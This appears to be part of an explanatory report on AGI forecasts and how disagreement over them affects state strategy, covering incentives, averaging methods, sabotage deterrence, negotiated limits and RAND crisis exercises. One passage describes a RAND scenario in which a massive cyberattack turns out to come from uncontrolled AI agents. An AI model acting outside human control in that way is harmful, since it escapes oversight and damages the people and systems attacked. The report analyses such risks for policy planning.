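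### Incentives and secrecy

AI companies benefit from claims of rapid progress, which attract investors, staff and government attention. Webster notes that American technology leaders can gain from both promises and warnings about AGI, and that they would keep a head start even if progress were slower. Critics have interests too. A commentator known for doubting AI may lose standing by changing his mind, and LeCun's company benefits if investors consider language models a dead end.

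In China the incentives are different. Webster argues that Chinese technologists who privately expect AGI soon have reason not to say so, because the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible threat to political stability. American and Chinese experts could therefore sound far apart in public even if their private forecasts were the same.

A listener can discount a biased statement without ignoring it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030. She also thinks that the head of an AI company would predict AGI by then 90 percent of the time if it were coming, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing him predict it should raise her estimate to 39 percent. If he instead said that AGI would not arrive by 2030, her estimate should fall to about 10 percent, because he would be four times as likely to say that if it were true as if it were false.

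But incentives can't explain most of the disagreement. Colleagues at the same organisation have broadly similar incentives and still disagree. Erdil has an AI company to promote, yet he expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Webster mentions national security specialists, such as the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who expect AGI soon because of their own technical assessments and their wariness of China. The belief can also come before the incentive, since people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

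Anyone can find a motive for the other side's claims, but a motive is only a good reason to check a claim and does not make it false. One reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI safety researchers might be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He thought superforecasters had less to lose by raising their estimates a little. However, superforecasters also have a reputation for caution to protect.

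Often nobody outside an AI company can check the evidence it holds. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data about AI's role in AI research, such as internal measures of productivity and records of code changes, belong to the laboratories. They suggest that companies share these data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Even METR's report on Anthropic reached the public with much of its evidence removed. Experts who seem to share the evidence may therefore share only the public part of it, so an insider and an outsider can disagree even when both reason well from what they have seen.

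Secrecy causes the same problem inside governments. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that policy analysts cannot know everything their own side knows, or reliably evaluate classified claims. The people with the best access disagree with one another, and many of them work for the companies that have the most to gain, which makes it hard for outsiders to defer to them.

### Is investment evidence?

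Some forecasters treat companies' spending on AI as evidence that AGI is near. That spending is unprecedented in the field. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology firms now spend hundreds of times as much on AI every year.

A company may spend heavily even if it thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose staying in the race costs $100 billion, and losing it would cost the company $2 trillion if AGI arrives. If the spending would fully prevent that loss, it is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 5 percent. Many sceptics would accept a chance that high, so the spending is weak evidence that AGI is probable.

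Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest the most also tend to make the boldest predictions. A forecaster who treats both as evidence that AGI is near may therefore be counting one belief twice. Suppose she starts with a 30 percent probability that AGI is near, and thinks a company's prediction and its spending are each twice as likely if it is near than if it is not. If she treats the two as independent, her estimate rises to 63 percent. But if the company spends only because its leaders believe their own prediction, her estimate should rise only to 46 percent.

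Revenue is more independent evidence, because customers decide for themselves whether AI is worth paying for. But they pay mainly for what it can do today, so revenue is weak evidence about whether present methods will lead to AGI. Investment also funds the compute that drives progress, so it can help make a forecast of early AGI come true even if the investors had no special knowledge.

### When to average forecasts

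Averaging works well when forecasters are estimating the same thing and make different mistakes, because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low. It works less well when they make the same mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two forecasters, then *n* equally skilled forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth only about two. AI forecasters read the same reports and often one another's work. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable to pay attention when well-informed peers do so, but agreement among them then adds little evidence.

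An average can also obscure a split between two incompatible views. The average of two camps' dates may be a year that neither camp expects, so it is better to average their probabilities. If one camp gives AGI by 2035 an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent, an observer who trusts both equally should estimate 45 percent. That estimate is less stable than 45 percent from a group that agrees, because a discovery that settled which camp was right would move it to 80 or 10 percent.

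Sarma and colleagues prefer to describe three groups of experts rather than average their forecast dates. "Scaling maximalists" expect present methods, with small improvements, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. Averaging the three would mix forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of how soon it will change the economy.

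When forecasts are as far apart as those of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, the combined estimate can depend heavily on the method of averaging. The groups' final medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Their plain average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7 percent. If the medians had been 15 and 20 percent, both methods would have given a little over 17 percent.

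## What changes for states if one forecast or another is right?

Whether AI makes war more likely depends more on whether a lead in AI would let one state overpower another before it could respond than on when AGI arrives. If advances come gradually, a state that falls behind can adapt and would gain little by attacking the leader. If a small lead quickly becomes decisive, the state that is behind may think it has to attack while it still can. Governments have to choose a strategy without knowing which forecast is right, and a strategy that suits one forecast can be dangerous if the other is right.

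### A scenario with two states

Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of which leads in AI that matters for military power. The leader can keep racing or make an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other nation, which will always be behind, can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI appear gradually, the trailing nation loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If they appear abruptly and are decisive, waiting may be worse for it than a war.

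A simple sum shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose that attacking costs the weaker state 20 units and is certain to stop its rival, while suffering the rival's decisive advantage would cost 100. These figures are invented. If *p* is the probability that the rival will gain such an advantage, then

expected cost of waiting = p × 100

Attacking looks better than waiting when *p* is above 20 percent. If a president's advisers put *p* at 5 percent, she expects to lose 5 by waiting and should hold back. If they put it at 50 percent, she expects to lose 50 by waiting and should attack.

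*p* is the probability that the rival will get AGI first, multiplied by the probability that AGI would then be decisive. If these are 50 and 10 percent, *p* is only 5 percent. Even someone who expects AGI next year can therefore see no case for an attack.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to think the second probability is low between nuclear powers. No state could test a disarming first strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a harbour. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

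In Pruet and colleagues' third case, "spiky" AI, the danger depends on the field in which the AI excels. If a rival's lead in one field would cause a loss of 30 instead of 100, attacking looks better only above 67 percent. A lead in finding submarines could cause a far larger loss. Pruet and colleagues also note that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time, so the first group to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many.

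### What the sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that the rival does not retaliate. If retaliation caused a further loss of 40, the threshold would rise from 20 to 60 percent. A 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that caused a loss of 1,000 would add an expected loss of 100, and attacking would never be worthwhile. Secret sabotage is more tempting because a state that expects to escape blame also expects no retaliation.

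An attack may also fail, or delay the rival by only a few months. If it has an even chance of working, the threshold doubles to 40 percent.

Mistakes about the rival's progress are harder to deal with. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its intelligence service then warns that this is happening. The service would give that warning 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The government should raise its estimate to 33 percent, which is high enough to favor an attack, even though there is a two-thirds chance that the warning is false. A government that started at 5 percent would reach only 19 percent, just below the level at which it would attack.

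The two states might also agree on limits. Suppose the weaker state loses 10 under an agreement, but the agreement cuts the danger from 50 percent to 5 percent. The weaker state's total expected loss is then 15, less than it would lose by attacking. The leader would have to give up some of its lead, but might accept this to avoid being attacked.

### Why belief alone can cause a war

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the volume, argues that the true rate of progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. A state might attack to stop progress that its rival is not making. In the calculation above, a company that falsely claims to have AGI could push another government's estimate past the threshold, from 15 to 25 percent, without any change in what AI can do.

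Fear can also reinforce itself, because a leading state that expects an attack may hide its research, which makes its rival more suspicious. Conversely, Pruet and colleagues argue that a nation is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. It decided against attacking, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Mueller points out that a frightened government also has to conclude that attacking is a good idea, and that China might not want to stop American research at all, since it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to use it better.

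### Strategies and the forecasts behind them

The table shows how five strategies might work out under two of the forecasts.

| Strategy | If advances are gradual | If a small lead is quickly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Gains a modest lead but raises the risk of accidents | Might win outright, or provoke an attack |
| Threatened sabotage | Risks war over a small advantage | Might stop a rival whose progress is visible |
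| Rideout | Gives defences time to adapt | Fails if the rival's first move is overwhelming |
| National resilience | Lets a slower state catch up | May not take effect in time |
| Negotiated limits | Leaves time to negotiate | Most needed, with the least time to agree |

The case for racing depends on an early and abrupt advance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage" and that China has a clear path to competing for it. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a different argument for speed in Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on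 safety. This and the fear that racing would cause in the losing state are the main objections to it. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a state is unlikely to offer if it thinks coming first is decisive.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by threatened sabotage. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, first covertly, for example by spoiling a training run, and then by bombing data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, allow some inspection of data centres, and build data centres far from cities. The strategy assumes that superintelligence could be decisive and that rivals could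 tell when a state was getting close to it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts both assumptions. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. He adds that the nuclear doctrine, by contrast, worked because neither side could gain by striking first. His objection about thresholds is especially strong if AI speeds up its own development, since the crucial progress could then happen on chips that a company already owns.

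Mazarr's alternative combines mutual promises not to attack AI programmes with better intelligence, continued investment and resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks leaders on both sides will see this clearly enough to stay calm. His confidence in leaders is optimistic, given that specialists disagree about the question despite having far more time to study it.

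RAND's "Rideout" proposal depends less on how fast AI advances. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare counters to fast-changing enemy weapons, with the aim of neither winning the AI race nor slowing it. The strategy works only if the United States can survive a rival's temporary lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States might not survive one, and compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

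National resilience is a broader strategy for limiting the damage AI causes throughout a society. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that states should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose the first country to adopt advanced AI gains 100 units of benefit a year but loses 40 to such incidents. A second country starts two years later with the same yearly gain but loses only 20. By the end of the first country's eighth year, both will have the same total net gain, and the second will be ahead from then on. This argument assumes that benefits accumulate steadily. If early gains compound, or the leader uses its lead to hold others back, the second country may never catch up.

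To negotiate limits, states need time, and both sides must fear an unrestricted race. In a mathematical model built by RAND, states weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of moving fast. A simpler example shows how the forecast can change their choice. Suppose two states each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. If racing alone were worth only 2, as people who expect gradual progress might think, each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

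Trust is difficult because AI is hard to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' volume that civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine a state's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. Such standards would help inspectors find military systems but wouldn't limit a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence.

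The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The talks could lead to limits, but they do not restrict which AI systems either country trains.

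### RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might advise an American president in an AI crisis. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and usually involve ten to sixteen people, who play senior members of the National Security Council. They receive intelligence reports, discuss what the reports mean and recommend a response, then repeat the process after the situation changes. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team held 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year.

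*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

Predd and colleagues report that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check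 them quickly.

Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a massive cyberattack that turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. Before participants knew the source, they recommended incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. The exercises show that people given the same briefing can recommend opposite policies because they hold different beliefs about AI. They can't predict what a real president would do, because the participants risked nothing and RAND wrote the scenarios.

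### Planning without an agreed date

"Driving in the Dark", a 2011 paper by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, argues that defence planners can't avoid making predictions but should expect many of them to fail. It therefore recommends that they shorten the time between designing equipment and using it, choose equipment that can serve several purposes, buy more for the short term and keep competing approaches alive. A submarine designed to last 42 years is nearly the opposite of this, although there may be no short-lived substitute.

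Some actions are useful under every forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the United States Capitol in September 2025, held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Participants disagreed about dates but broadly supported "no-regrets" actions. The options the Federation drew from the meeting include giving the government its own experts to test AI, rehearsing crises and setting up trusted ways for companies to share warnings. These steps are fairly cheap, but hardening a power grid is expensive, and a government that expects slow progress may regret doing it early.

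For expensive measures, a government can decide in advance to act when a specified event occurs. The federation suggests watching for abilities that matter to security, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, rather than for examination scores. The warning time is then

warning time = doublings left × doubling time

Suppose a government thinks danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person eight months, and plans to act when AI can do tasks that take one month. The task length would have to double three times in between, which takes a year if each doubling takes four months. If the government's preparations take 18 months, they would finish too late. If the doubling time fell to two months, the government would have to start preparing nine doublings before the danger, when AI can do tasks that take a person about two and a half hours. Leading models reached roughly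 that length in 2025.

States sometimes have to act decades before a danger arrives. An enemy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to break the code. If replacing a code takes ten years and messages must stay secret for another twenty, the work has to start thirty years before anyone can break the old one. It therefore makes little difference whether a forecast puts that break two years away or ten, because in both cases the work should already have started.

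The main objection to triggers is that a very fast advance might leave no time to observe and respond, especially if it happened inside a company that kept its results secret. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, so they favour preparing detailed response plans beforehand. A government could go further and authorise some measures in advance, such as disconnecting military networks or moving to backup communications. The risk is acceptable for defensive measures like these, because a false alarm would cause only expense and inconvenience, whereas a false alarm that set off pre-authorised sabotage could start a war.
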